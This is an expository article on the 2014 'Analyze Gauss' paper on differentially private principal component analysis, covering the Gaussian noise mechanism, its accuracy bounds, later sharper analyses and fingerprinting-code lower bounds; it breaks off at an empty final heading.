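# "Analyze Gauss": differentially private principal component analysis by adding Gaussian noise to the covariance matrix

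## What private principal component analysis has to achieve

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a dataset varies most. Analysts use it to shrink tables with many columns, remove noise and extract correlations. When each row describes a person, the directions can reveal something about those people. Differentially private PCA is meant to compute the directions while limiting what anyone can learn about a single person's row.

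In *Analyze Gauss*, published at the 2014 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), Cynthia Dwork, Kunal Talwar, Abhradeep Thakurta and Li Zhang studied a method that adds Gaussian noise once to a matrix computed from the data. They proved that in the worst case no method with the same kind of privacy guarantee can do much better.

### PCA on a small table

Suppose four people have each rated two films on a scale from −1 to 1.

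| Person | Film 1 | Film 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

In general, the table is an m × n matrix A, with a row for each person and a column for each attribute. PCA works from the n × n matrix AᵀA. This is the sum of one matrix aᵀa per person, where a is the person's row and aᵀa holds the products of every pair of entries in it. For the four film-goers, AᵀA has 1.34 in both diagonal entries and 1.12 in the other two. Dwork and colleagues call AᵀA the covariance matrix, "slightly abusing terminology". A statistician would first subtract each column's average and then divide by the number of people.

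An eigenvector of AᵀA is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Here the direction (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue λ₁ = 2.46 and the direction (1, −1)/√2 has λ₂ = 0.22. Each eigenvalue is also the sum of the rows' squared lengths after they are projected onto that direction. The unprojected rows have a total of 2.68, so the first direction, roughly "likes films", accounts for 92% of the variation in the table.

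That sum of squared lengths after projection is the captured variance. The top-k subspace, V_k in the paper's notation, is the span of the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues. It captures λ₁ + … + λ_k, the most any k-dimensional subspace can capture. A private algorithm has to output a k-dimensional subspace that captures nearly as much.

### Why an exact answer leaks

If the owner of the table publishes AᵀA exactly, an attacker who already knows the ratings of persons 1, 2 and 3 can subtract those three rows' contributions from it. The contributions add up to 1.25 on the diagonal and 1.21 off it. Subtracting them leaves 0.09 on the diagonal and −0.09 off it, which is aᵀa for person 4. The diagonal entries are the squares of the two ratings, so both ratings have size 0.3, and the negative off-diagonal entries mean that they have opposite signs. So person 4's row is (0.3, −0.3) or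 (−0.3, 0.3). Person 4's only protection is that the attacker can't tell which, because a and −a give the same matrix. The same subtraction works for any m and n.

Publishing only the eigenvectors reveals less, but the attacker can still test guesses for the missing row by computing the subspace each guess would produce and discarding the guesses whose subspace does not match the published one. Removing names does not solve the problem either. Hardt and Roth (2011), in *Beating Randomized Response on Incoherent Matrices*, cite the film ratings that Netflix released without names for a public contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov re-identified many of the users by matching their ratings against public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

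### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how far the output can depend on any one person. Call two matrices A and A′ neighbours if they differ in exactly one row; a row of zeros can stand for a person who is absent. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(A) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(A′) ∈ O] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's row can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. Smaller values of either parameter give stronger protection. Privacy is called pure when δ = 0 and approximate when δ is small and positive. The 2014 paper uses approximate privacy.

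The δ has to be very small, as an example from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), shows. In the example, a scheme picks one of the m people at random and publishes that person's record. It exposes somebody every time, but it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/m because changing one row affects the output with probability only 1/m. Chaudhuri, Sarwate and Sinha, in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Differentially-Private Principal Components* (2012), pass on a recommendation to keep δ below 1/m².

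The guarantee holds however much the attacker already knows, even if they know every row but one. It does not prevent people from drawing conclusions about someone from general patterns. If a database shows that smoking is associated with heart disease, an observer who knows that someone smokes will revise their estimate of that person's risk. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues do not count this as a breach. Allowing such inferences is essential for PCA because its whole output consists of general patterns.

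To achieve the guarantee one can add noise in proportion to a quantity's sensitivity. The sensitivity Δ of a function f is the largest Euclidean distance between f(A) and f(A′) over all pairs of neighbours. The Gaussian mechanism computes f(A) and adds to each of its entries an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation

τ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Two rules make the definition convenient to work with. First, further processing of a private output does not weaken the privacy guarantee. If an analyst applies a function to the output of M, any set of final results corresponds to a set of outputs of M, which the definition already covers. Anyone who holds a private version of AᵀA can therefore compute its top eigenvectors for every k under the same guarantee. Second, two analyses of the original data that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (2ε, 2δ)-differentially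 private.

The first rule is also why the noise is added to the matrix AᵀA and not to its eigenvectors, which one person's data can change much more. As Chaudhuri and colleagues point out, changing one person's data can turn the top eigenvector by 90 degrees. If five people have the row (1, 0) and five have (0, 1), an eleventh person with either row determines which of the two directions is the top eigenvector. Noise large enough to hide that change would destroy the answer.

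### Why no row may be longer than one

How much less depends on the length of the rows. Adding or removing a person with row a changes AᵀA by aᵀa. The size of that change, taken as the root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm), is the square of the length of a. A row of length 10 changes the matrix by 100, and if rows can have any length then no finite amount of noise is enough. Dwork and colleagues therefore assume that every row has length at most one, which gives Δ = 1. (Swapping one person's row for another's can change the matrix by as much as √2, when the two rows are perpendicular, so a guarantee against swaps needs slightly more noise.)

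With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻¹², the formula gives noise of about 15 per entry of AᵀA. For the four-person table, those entries are near 1, so the noise is much larger than the data. For a table of 100,000 people with the same mix of tastes, the entries are 33,500 and 28,000, and the noise is still about 15.

The rows of real data are seldom all short enough, so the paper divides any row that is too long by its length. This does not harm privacy, because rescaling a row uses only that row and neighbours remain neighbours. It does change the question slightly, since people with extreme records count for less, but this is often desirable for PCA. Nguyen, Ene and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Power Iteration Method for Differentially Private PCA*, observe that a single very long row could otherwise dominate the result, whereas the aim is to find structure that most of the data share. They add that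 Euclidean length is the natural measure because PCA is a least-squares method. In face recognition, where each row is an image, researchers already normalise the images for reasons unrelated to privacy.

### Protecting a row or an entry

The definition of neighbours determines what is protected, and researchers have used different definitions. Hardt and Roth (2012), in *Beyond worst-case analysis in private singular vector computation*, call two matrices neighbours if they differ in a single entry, by at most 1. Applied to film ratings, their guarantee hides whether a person liked a particular film, but not necessarily the person's overall taste, which shows in hundreds of entries. If each row holds one person's ratings, protecting the whole row covers all of them together. Similarly, in a network, one can hide a single link between two people or a person with all their links.

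Protecting single entries rather than whole rows allows greater accuracy. The error in Hardt and Roth's method depends on the coherence of the matrix, which is roughly the size of the largest coordinates in its singular vectors, and hardly on the number of attributes. Coherence is low in many real tables. One can extend an entry-level method to rows by treating a changed row as n changed entries, but according to Nguyen and colleagues this means reducing ε by a factor of about √n, and the error grows by the same factor.

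A limit on the change in one entry also depends on the choice of columns, whereas Euclidean length, like captured variance, stays the same when the axes are rotated. For data about people, the row is usually the right unit to protect, because the person bears the harm if their record is disclosed. Dwork and colleagues chose it for this reason, while acknowledging that it makes useful accuracy harder to reach.

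### What the private subspace is for

Many private algorithms have errors that grow with the dimension n, even when the data lie close to a subspace of far fewer dimensions. Dwork and colleagues propose that an analyst first use a private algorithm to find a k-dimensional subspace B that captures most of the variance. The analyst then projects the records onto B and runs a second private algorithm on the projected records, which have k coordinates instead of n.

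The subspace B can be public, because a private algorithm produced it. The projected records must stay secret, because each is a function of one person's row and publishing it would expose much of that row. Both steps use the original data, so their privacy losses add up and each step gets only a share of ε. The plan helps only if B misses little of the variance and the second algorithm gains more from the smaller dimension than it loses from the smaller share of ε. Finding B is itself a private computation on n attributes, so the rest of the plan depends on how accurate that first step is.

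Some applications need no second private algorithm. Many recommender systems base a user's suggestions on that user's own ratings and the covariance between items. The ratings don't need to be hidden from the user who gave them, so it is enough to make AᵀA private. McSherry and Mironov had already used this observation to build private recommenders.

### Earlier ways of adding the noise

Blum, Dwork and colleagues proposed adding noise to AᵀA in *Practical Privacy* (2005), nine years before "Analyze Gauss". They described a database whose trusted administrator answers a limited number of queries with slight noise, and named this framework SuLQ, for "sub-linear queries". In their PCA example, the analyst asks for each of the n² entries of the covariance matrix and computes eigenvectors from the noisy answers.

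The noise was much larger than the Gaussian mechanism's. Chaudhuri and colleagues give its variance for a matrix divided by the number of people; undoing that division leaves a standard deviation of √8 · n · log(n/δ)/ε per entry. For 100 attributes, with the ε and δ used above and natural logarithms, that is about 18,000, against 15 for the Gaussian mechanism. The full version of *Analyze Gauss* puts the noise at order n and the loss of captured variance at order kn. The formula in Chaudhuri and colleagues points to a larger loss over k directions, of order kn^(3/2), because independent noise of size n in every entry can stretch some direction by about n^(3/2). Their own analysis for k = 1 agrees, since it finds that the number of people the method needs grows at least as fast as n^(3/2). They also noticed that independent noise in all n² entries makes the matrix asymmetric, so its eigenvalues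 may be complex, and they fixed this by using the same noise on both sides of the diagonal.

Adding noise to AᵀA in this way came to be called "randomized response", which Dwork and colleagues call a misnomer. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues define randomized response as perturbing each person's data separately before release, so that no central server ever sees the originals. Hardt and Roth had used the term for adding noise to the entries of A itself, which is defensible because people could add the noise to their own rows. But every entry of AᵀA is a sum over all m people, so somebody has to hold the whole table before adding the noise, and everyone in the table has to trust that party.

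The large reduction in noise began with *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity* in 2006. Under SuLQ, each of the n² entries of the covariance matrix counted as a separate query that added to the privacy loss. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues treated the matrix as a single answer and bounded how far one person's data could move all its entries together. They measured each row by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If that sum is at most γ for every row, changing one row moves the entries of the centred and averaged covariance matrix by at most 8γ²/m in total, and the total noise they needed was smaller than under SuLQ by a factor of order n.

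The noise required depends on how the change in AᵀA is measured. A row with n equal entries of 1/√n has Euclidean length 1, but its absolute values add up to √n, so γ² equals n and the noise per entry again grows in proportion to n. Under the Euclidean measure, the same row changes AᵀA by exactly 1 for any n. Dwork, Talwar, Thakurta and Zhang analysed this measure with Gaussian noise, which fits it but requires a positive δ.

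## Adding Gaussian noise to the covariance matrix and how accurate the result is

The algorithm that Dwork and colleagues analysed is short. Given a table A whose rows all have length at most one, the trusted holder of the data

1. computes the n × n matrix AᵀA;
2. draws a symmetric matrix E of Gaussian noise and forms Ĉ = AᵀA + E;
3. finds the k eigenvectors of Ĉ with the largest eigenvalues, which span the private subspace V̂_k.

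To generate E, the holder draws an independent Gaussian number for each entry on or above the diagonal, with mean zero and standard deviation τ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, and copies the entries above the diagonal to their mirror positions below it. The copying does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the lower half of AᵀA only repeats the upper half. Algorithm 1 in the paper ends with the release of Ĉ, so the third step is further processing of Ĉ.

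### How large the noise has to be

This value of τ assumes a sensitivity of 1, which is correct when a person joins or leaves the table. When a person with row b replaces a person with row a, AᵀA changes by aᵀa − bᵀb, whose squared entries add up to

|a|⁴ + |b|⁴ − 2(a·b)².

This can be as large as 2, so the sensitivity for replacement is √2. The abstract of the 2014 paper describes protection when a row is added or removed, and the noise is sufficient for that. The paper's formal definition, under which neighbours differ in exactly one row, also covers replacement. Protecting against replacement requires multiplying τ by √2, or keeping τ and accepting an ε that is √2 times larger.

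Dwork and colleagues also state the formula for τ for any positive ε, but *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) points out that the classical theorem covers only ε below 1. Balle and Wang proved that for large ε the noise must be at least 1/√(2ε) times the sensitivity. This minimum shrinks more slowly than the formula's noise, which scales as 1/ε. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula falls below the minimum once ε exceeds about 56. For ε between 1 and 56, one has to check separately whether the formula gives enough noise.

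For small ε the formula gives more noise than necessary. Its proof uses the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under one table than under its neighbour, and ensures that this loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. That is enough for differential privacy, but more than the definition demands. Balle and Wang replaced it with an exact condition. Gaussian noise of scale τ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for a quantity of sensitivity Δ if and only if

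Φ(Δ/(2τ) − ετ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2τ) − ετ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most t. A computer can find the smallest suitable τ by binary search. For ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 1, it is 8.06, while the classical formula gives 10.6. The exact calibration therefore removes 42% of the variance of the noise without weakening the guarantee.

### The loss in the worst case

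Write C for AᵀA, and Π and Π̂ for the matrices that project onto V_k and V̂_k. The variance that V_k captures is tr(ΠC), where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. No k-dimensional subspace captures more of the noisy matrix Ĉ than V̂_k does, so

tr(Π̂C) + tr(Π̂E) ≥ tr(ΠC) + tr(ΠE).

Rearranging shows that the captured variance lost to the noise, tr(ΠC) − tr(Π̂C), is at most tr(Π̂E) − tr(ΠE). Each trace on the right sums the effect of E along k perpendicular directions, and the effect along any one direction has magnitude at most the spectral norm ‖E‖, so the loss is at most 2k‖E‖.

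Random matrix theory gives a norm ‖E‖ close to 2τ√n. The norm would be τn if every entry of E were equal to τ, but it is smaller because the entries have random signs and largely cancel in every direction. The loss is therefore at most about 4kτ√n, which is of order k√n for fixed ε and δ.

This bound does not depend on the number of people, m, or on the eigenvalues. The variance in the table can grow in proportion to m, so the same loss can be a smaller share of the variance in a larger table. Without further assumptions about the table, no private method can improve on the order k√n by more than logarithmic factors.

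### What an eigengap adds

The argument above allows tr(Π̂E) and tr(ΠE) to be as far apart as possible. If V̂_k is close to V_k, the two traces are nearly equal and the loss is much smaller. Dwork and colleagues used this to prove a second bound for the same algorithm.

They measured the closeness with a version of the sin-Θ theorem of Davis and Kahan, which limits how far a perturbation can turn the eigenvectors of a matrix. If θ is the largest angle between V_k and V̂_k, and the eigengap is larger than ‖E‖, then

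sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (λ_k − λ_{k+1} − ‖E‖).

Intuitively, a direction outside V_k has a stretch factor of at most λ_{k+1}, so the noise must make up the difference between λ_{k+1} and λ_k before that direction can displace one inside V_k. The denominator includes ‖E‖ because the noise may have narrowed this gap.

It remains to turn the angle into a loss of variance. The difference between the two traces is at most ‖E‖ times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of Π̂ − Π. At most 2k of those eigenvalues are non-zero, so their sum is at most √(2k) times the Frobenius norm of Π̂ − Π, which in turn is at most 2√k · sin θ. Multiplying these factors gives

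loss ≤ 2√2 · k‖E‖² / (λ_k − λ_{k+1} − ‖E‖).

When the gap λ_k − λ_{k+1} is large, this bound is of order τ²kn/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}). It is tighter than the worst-case bound once the gap exceeds about 2.4‖E‖.

Suppose each person's row is an independent draw from a distribution with an eigengap. The gap in AᵀA then grows in proportion to m while the noise stays the same, so both the loss and its share of the total go to zero as more people join. Purely random Gaussian rows have no structure to find, but they still produce gaps of order √m/n² by chance. With gaps this small, the eigengap bound beats the worst-case bound only when m is of order n⁵, which is ten billion people for 100 attributes.

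For some tables, λ doesn't drop sharply at the chosen k but does a little further on. If λ₁₀ and λ₁₁ are close and λ₁₂ is far below them, an analyst can keep eleven noisy directions and compare them with the best ten. Dwork and colleagues state that the top k′ ≥ k noisy directions, V̂_k′, capture as much variance as V_k, minus a loss of order k′n/(λ_k − λ_{k′+1}). Their printed proof has a gap when k′ > k, because it treats V̂_k′ as close to V_k, which is impossible when V̂_k′ has more dimensions. The result still holds, as one can show by comparing V̂_k′ with the subspace that combines V_k with the directions of V̂_k′ perpendicular to V_k. These two subspaces share k′ − k directions and differ only slightly in the other k.

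### A worked example

An analyst wants the single top direction of a table with 100 attributes and eigenvalues λ₁ = 3000 and λ₂ = 1000, using ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The classical formula gives τ ≈ 10.6, so ‖E‖ is about 2 × 10.6 × √100 = 212. The second column of results below is for a table with twice as many people and the same mix of rows, which doubles both eigenvalues.

| | Original table | Twice as many people |
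|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ | 3000 and 1000 | 6000 and 2000 |
| Worst-case bound on the loss | 424 | 424 |
| Eigengap bound on the loss | 71 | 34 |
| Eigengap bound as a share of λ₁ | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Largest angle between true and private direction | 6.8° | 3.2° |

With Balle and Wang's calibration, the two bounds for the original table fall to 322 and 40.

The expected loss is smaller than any of these figures. To a first approximation, the noise rotates the top eigenvector towards the j-th one by E₁ⱼ/(λ₁ − λ_j), where E₁ⱼ is the noise between those two directions and has a standard deviation of at most 10.6. This reduces the captured variance by E₁ⱼ²/(λ₁ − λ_j). The gap λ₁ − λ_j is at least 2000 for each of the 99 other directions, so the expected loss is less than 6 out of 3000.

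### Closeness of the subspace and of the reconstructed matrix

Some analysts care more about finding the right directions than about captured variance, for instance because they want to interpret the directions. The sin-Θ theorem bounds the spectral norm of Π̂ − Π by a quantity of order τ√n/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}), which does not grow with k. The bound is √k times larger in the Frobenius norm, which adds up the errors over all the directions. Both bounds need an eigengap, since the top-k subspace isn't uniquely defined without one.

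Others need the weights as well as the directions, so that they can approximate AᵀA using only k directions. The best such approximation, C_k, keeps the top k eigenvalues of AᵀA and their eigenvectors and sets the other eigenvalues to zero. Doing the same to Ĉ gives a private version, Ĉ_k. Dwork and colleagues proved, without assuming an eigenvalue gap, that the error of Ĉ_k in approximating AᵀA exceeds that of C_k by at most order τ√n in the spectral norm and order τk√n in the Frobenius norm. The spectral bound holds because Ĉ_k differs from Ĉ by at most λ_{k+1} + ‖E‖, and Ĉ differs from AᵀA by ‖E‖. The total error is therefore at most λ_{k+1} + 2‖E‖, compared with λ_{k+1} for C_k.

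The private subspace can be far from the true one even when the reconstruction error increases only slightly. Suppose AᵀA is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1000 and 999 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k = 1. The best approximation keeps the 1000 and has an error of 999. If the noise lowers the first entry by 2, the second entry becomes the larger one, so the private approximation keeps 999 in the second position and nothing in the first, for an error of 1000. The error rises by only 1, but the chosen direction turns by 90 degrees and the two approximations differ by 1000 in the spectral norm.

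The captured variance has also fallen by only 1, which is why the worst-case bound doesn't need an eigengap. When the gap is small, the noise may well lead the algorithm to return the wrong direction, but that direction captures nearly as much variance as the right one. A program that compresses the data therefore loses almost nothing, but a researcher who interprets the top direction could be badly misled.

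### Adding noise to the projection instead

The full version of the 2014 paper contains a second algorithm, for tables with a clear eigengap. It computes V_k exactly and then adds noise to the projection matrix Π. One person's row can turn the top eigenvector by 90 degrees only if the gap is small. When the gap is much larger than 1, the sin-Θ theorem shows that adding or removing one row moves Π by at most about √2/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}) in the Frobenius norm, so a little noise is enough to hide the change.

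The gap also depends on the data, so noise scaled to the exact gap could reveal information about the data. The algorithm therefore estimates the gap privately first. An extra row raises each eigenvalue by between 0 and 1, so it changes the gap by at most 1, and noise of order 1/ε protects the estimate. An estimate above the true gap would lead to too little noise, so the algorithm subtracts a safety margin of order ln(1/δ)/ε to make this very unlikely. This is a variant of "propose-test-release", in which an algorithm proposes a bound on the sensitivity, tests privately whether the bound holds for the data, and may decline to answer if it does not.

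The resulting subspace is about as accurate as the one from Algorithm 1. Π has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its eigengap is 1, and the noise added to it has a norm of order τ√n/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}). Dwork and colleagues proposed this algorithm to save computing time when most entries of A are zero. It is less flexible than releasing Ĉ because its output works for only one k.

### Sharper analyses of the same mechanism

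The 2014 bound of k√n on the Frobenius error of Ĉ_k cannot be the best possible for every k. When k = n, the approximation drops nothing, so its error is the Frobenius norm of E, which is of order n, while the bound gives n^(3/2).

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2022), in *Re-Analyze Gauss*, closed this gap for tables whose top eigenvalues are well separated. They modeled the noise as accumulating gradually, with each entry of AᵀA following a continuous-time random walk, called Brownian motion, until it has picked up the full amount of noise. The eigenvectors turn during this walk, and according to equations discovered by Dyson, each pair mixes at a rate inversely proportional to the difference between their current eigenvalues. The random pushes in different directions are independent, so their squares add up, which gives a smaller total than the sin-Θ approach gets by adding worst-case errors.

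The result is that the expected Frobenius distance between Ĉ_k and C_k is at most of order

τ√(kn) · λ_k/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}).

If the gap is a fixed fraction of λ_k, this bound is a factor of √k better than the 2014 bound. It also limits the distance between the two approximations, which is a stronger guarantee than limiting the extra reconstruction error. For the projection matrices, the Frobenius bound improves by the same factor if the gaps between the top eigenvalues are all at least comparable to the k-th gap.

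In return, the theorem requires each of the top k gaps to be at least about 8√(n ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is roughly 600 for the parameters of the worked example. Mangoubi and Vishnoi found that several real benchmark datasets in this field meet this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average over the noise, whereas the 2014 bounds hold with high probability.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2025), in *Private Low-Rank Approximation for Covariance Matrices, Dyson Brownian Motion, and Eigenvalue-Gap Bounds*, used complex Gaussian noise to reduce the requirement to the k-th gap alone. Their mechanism keeps only the real part of the final approximation. Complex noise makes the eigenvalues repel each other more strongly as they move, so near-collisions, which would let eigenvectors turn quickly, are rarer. They also showed that the extra reconstruction error is of order √(kn), up to slowly growing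 factors, with no condition on the gaps. They left open whether similar bounds hold in the spectral norm.

Tran, Vishnoi and Vu (2025), in *Spectral Perturbation Bounds for Low-Rank Approximation with Applications to Privacy*, settled that question. If the k-th eigengap is at least 4‖E‖, then

‖Ĉ_k − C_k‖ ≤ c · ‖E‖ · λ_k/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}),

with a constant c below 7. The spectral norm on the left measures the error in the worst direction, so a rotation like the one in the 2 × 2 example cannot hide in it. The theorem holds for any symmetric perturbation of that size. Gaussian noise, real or complex, has a norm of order τ√n with high probability, so no averaging is needed. Applying the earlier Frobenius bounds to the spectral norm would leave an extra factor of √k.

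Their proof writes each approximation as an integral along a closed curve in the complex plane that encloses the top k eigenvalues, instead of using the random walk. The curve crosses the real line halfway between λ_k and λ_{k+1}, and the condition on the gap ensures that the noise cannot push an eigenvalue across the curve. A second theorem reduces the error by up to a factor of √n when only a few eigenvalues are large and the noise acts weakly between their eigenvectors, as random noise usually does.

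Tran and colleagues also measured the error on real covariance matrices. On three standard benchmarks with 6 to 416 attributes, their main bound stayed within a factor of ten of the actual error. On gene-expression data from colon tumours, with 2000 attributes and k = 9, the bound was nearly 90 times too large. That ratio hardly changed as they increased the noise tenfold, so the bound predicts the error's growth with noise much better than its size.

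## Why no private method can do much better in the worst case

The Gaussian mechanism's worst-case loss of order k√n is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues proved this with fingerprinting codes, which Boneh and Shaw introduced in the 1990s to trace illegal copies of digital content.

### Fingerprinting codes

A distributor hides a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s, in each customer's copy of a film. Customers who compare their copies can find and alter the positions where their codewords differ, but not those where they all agree.

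| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | + | − | + | + | − |
| Customer 2 | + | + | − | + | − |
| Customer 3 | − | − | + | + | + |

If customers 1 and 2 make a pirated copy together, they can choose any signs for columns 2 and 3, but columns 1, 4 and 5 must stay +, + and −. The copy will therefore differ from customer 3's codeword in columns 1 and 5. A fingerprinting code has a random method for generating codewords and a tracing procedure. Given a forged word, the procedure identifies at least one forger with high probability and almost never identifies an innocent customer as a forger.

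Five columns are too few for reliable tracing, and *Smooth Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Algorithms via Padding-and-Permuting Fingerprinting Codes* (Peter, Tsfadia and Ullman, 2023) explains how many are needed. When m people forge a word of length n, its correlation with a typical forger's codeword is about n/m. Its correlation with an innocent person's codeword is due to chance and is of order √n. Forgers can be distinguished from innocent people when n/m is larger than √n, so a code with n columns can handle up to about √n forgers. Tardos constructed codes that achieve this up to logarithmic factors.

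### Accurate averages expose a participant

*Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) used these codes to show that privacy limits accuracy. Suppose a table contains the codewords of m people, and a private method publishes an estimate of each column's average. In a unanimous column the average is 1 or −1, so even a rough estimate has the right sign. The signs of the estimates therefore form a forged word, and the tracing procedure can identify someone in the table.

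Suppose it succeeds at least half the time. Then there is some person i whom it names with probability at least 1/(2m). Now replace that person's codeword with a blank row. Person i has become innocent, so the procedure names them only with some probability ξ, which a suitable code makes far smaller than 1/m. But differential privacy requires

1/(2m) ≤ e^ε · ξ + δ,

which is false if ξ and δ are both much smaller than 1/m and ε is of moderate size. The method therefore cannot be both private and accurate. To estimate the share of people with each of n attributes to within 1/3, a private method needs about √n people, whereas log n would be enough to estimate the shares in a population without privacy.

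The condition on δ is necessary. Without it, a method could publish the averages of about log n randomly chosen records, which would be accurate and would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ of about (log n)/m.

### Turning an eigenvector into a forged word

Dwork and colleagues extended the argument to PCA. They showed how to turn any accurate private method for finding the top eigenvector into a forger:

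1. Append 15n ones to each codeword, for a total of 16n columns.
2. Divide every entry by 4√n, so that each row has length one.
3. Shuffle the columns at random and flip the sign of each with probability 1/2.
4. Run the private method on the resulting table.
5. Undo the shuffle and the flips, and reverse the vector if its entries in the padding columns have a negative sum.
6. Read off the signs of the first n entries.

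The first three steps treat each row separately and the last two use only the method's private output, so the forged word is as private as that output.

The padding gives the table one dominant direction. A unit vector with equal entries in the padding columns and zeros elsewhere captures 15m/16, so λ₁ is at least that large. The eigenvalues add up to m, so λ₂ is at most m/16 and the eigengap is at least 7m/8.

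The top eigenvector v also has the right sign in every unanimous column. Because v = AᵀAv/λ₁, its entry in column j is the sum of a_ij(a_i·v) over all people i, divided by λ₁. In a unanimous column, the numbers a_ij are all 1/(4√n) or all −1/(4√n). With v suitably oriented, the padding makes every product a_i·v positive. None of these products exceeds 1, so their sum is at least the sum of their squares, which is λ₁. The entry therefore has the column's sign and a size of at least 1/(4√n). (Dwork and colleagues prove a bound ten times smaller, which affects only the constants.)

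The eigengap is so large that any vector capturing nearly as much variance as v must lie close to v. If the private answer captures at most m/100 less variance than v, its squared distance from v is at most 0.023. Each wrong sign in a unanimous column adds at least 1/(16n) to the squared distance, so at most 0.37n signs are wrong, about 2.4% of the 15n or more unanimous columns.

Tracing depends only on the original n columns, of which perhaps only n^(3/4) are unanimous. If the columns weren't shuffled, a method could get all of these unanimous columns wrong with almost no loss of captured variance. Shuffling prevents the method from distinguishing them from the padding, so its error rate on them is also about 2.4% and very unlikely to reach the 5% that the code tolerates.

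For a table with n columns and m rows, where m is about √n/log n, a (1, 1/n²)-private method comes within a small constant fraction of m of the best captured variance with probability at most 1/n. With a million columns, such a table has fewer than a hundred rows. The bound extends to larger tables because adding rows of zeros does not change AᵀA. So for every larger m, any such method loses at least order √n/log n on some table. For smaller ε, repeating every row 1/ε times raises the loss by a factor of 1/ε, matching the upper bound's dependence on ε.

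### Several directions and the list culling game

For k directions, Dwork and colleagues hide the real codebook among k − 1 decoys generated in the same way. They pad and shuffle each codebook separately, rotate it at random and stack the k resulting blocks in random order. Each block has one dominant direction, and the random rotations make these directions nearly perpendicular. A k-dimensional subspace that loses only a small fraction of the km rows' variance must therefore come close to the dominant directions of many blocks. Nothing in the data identifies the real block, so with constant probability the subspace comes close to its dominant direction too.

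The forger still has to find the right vector within the subspace. Even in a coarse grid over a k-dimensional subspace, the number of points grows exponentially with k. The padding can help the forger choose among them because its correct signs are known, but the vector that fits the padding best might still be wrong in the columns that matter.

Dwork and colleagues study this problem as a "list culling game". Dave has a string of n signs. Alice has a copy in which f random signs are missing, and Dave doesn't know which. He sends her a list of strings, at least one of which differs from his in less than a twentieth of the positions. Alice wins if she fills in the missing signs and gets less than a third of them wrong.

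If Alice picks the string that agrees best with all the signs she knows, she can get every missing sign wrong. Suppose n = 1000 and f = 10, and Dave's list contains every string that differs from his own in exactly ten positions. One of these strings is wrong in exactly the ten positions Alice is missing. It matches all 990 signs she knows, so she picks it.

Alice does better if she compares the strings on a random half of her known signs. Many strings now match all 495 signs she checks, because their ten errors all fall among the other 505 positions. If she takes the first such string on the list, her choice doesn't depend on which of the 505 signs are missing. The ten missing positions are then a random sample of the 505, so on average she gets only 0.2 of them wrong.

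This strategy works for lists of up to e^(cn) strings, for some constant c. In the proof, half the padding serves as the signs that Alice checks, and the unanimous codeword columns serve as the missing signs. The grid has few enough points for the strategy to work if k is at most a small constant fraction of n. With m again about √n/log n, the loss is a constant fraction of km, so it is of order k√n/log n.

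### Which k and which eigengaps the bound covers

"Analyze Gauss" states the lower bound for every k up to n in its summary, but its formal theorem covers only k up to a small constant fraction of n. The broader statement cannot be true, because at k = n the subspace is the whole space and the loss is zero. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace is the same as choosing n − k directions to drop, so the argument that bounds the Gaussian mechanism's loss by 2k‖E‖ also bounds it by 2(n − k)‖E‖. At k = n − 1, the loss is therefore at most of order √n, far below the n^(3/2) that the summary implies.

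The hard table for one direction is consistent with the better bound for tables with an eigengap, because that bound applies only when the gap exceeds the norm of the noise, which is of order √n. The table's gap is at least 7/8 of its total variance, but the total is only m, or about √n/log n, so the gap is too small for the bound to apply.

### Tables close to a low-dimensional subspace

The noise in the Gaussian mechanism has a norm of order √n no matter how simple the table is. Since λ_k is at most m/k, the mechanism needs about k√n people even when all the rows lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace. Other private methods can recover such a subspace exactly from about k people if the rows are well spread within it.

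Between these cases, the difficulty depends on the ratio r = √(λ_{k+1}/λ_k). Peter and colleagues showed that for k = 1, a private method needs about r√n people to lose at most a small constant fraction of m. They used the same kind of table as in 2014 but with more padding, which brings the rows closer to a single direction. In *On Differentially Private Subspace Estimation in a Distribution-Free Setting* (2024), Tsfadia extended the bound to kr√n for k directions.

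Tsfadia also gave an algorithm that exploits a small r. It divides the rows at random into groups of roughly k, finds each group's top-k subspace without privacy, and combines the subspaces privately. One person can affect only one group, and the groups' subspaces nearly coincide, so a little noise is enough. For small k, the number of people needed stops growing with n once r is below about 1/√n. λ_{k+1} must then be about n times smaller than λ_k, a much stronger requirement than an ordinary eigengap. The guarantee also assumes that λ_k is at least 1% of m/k.

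### The cost of pure privacy

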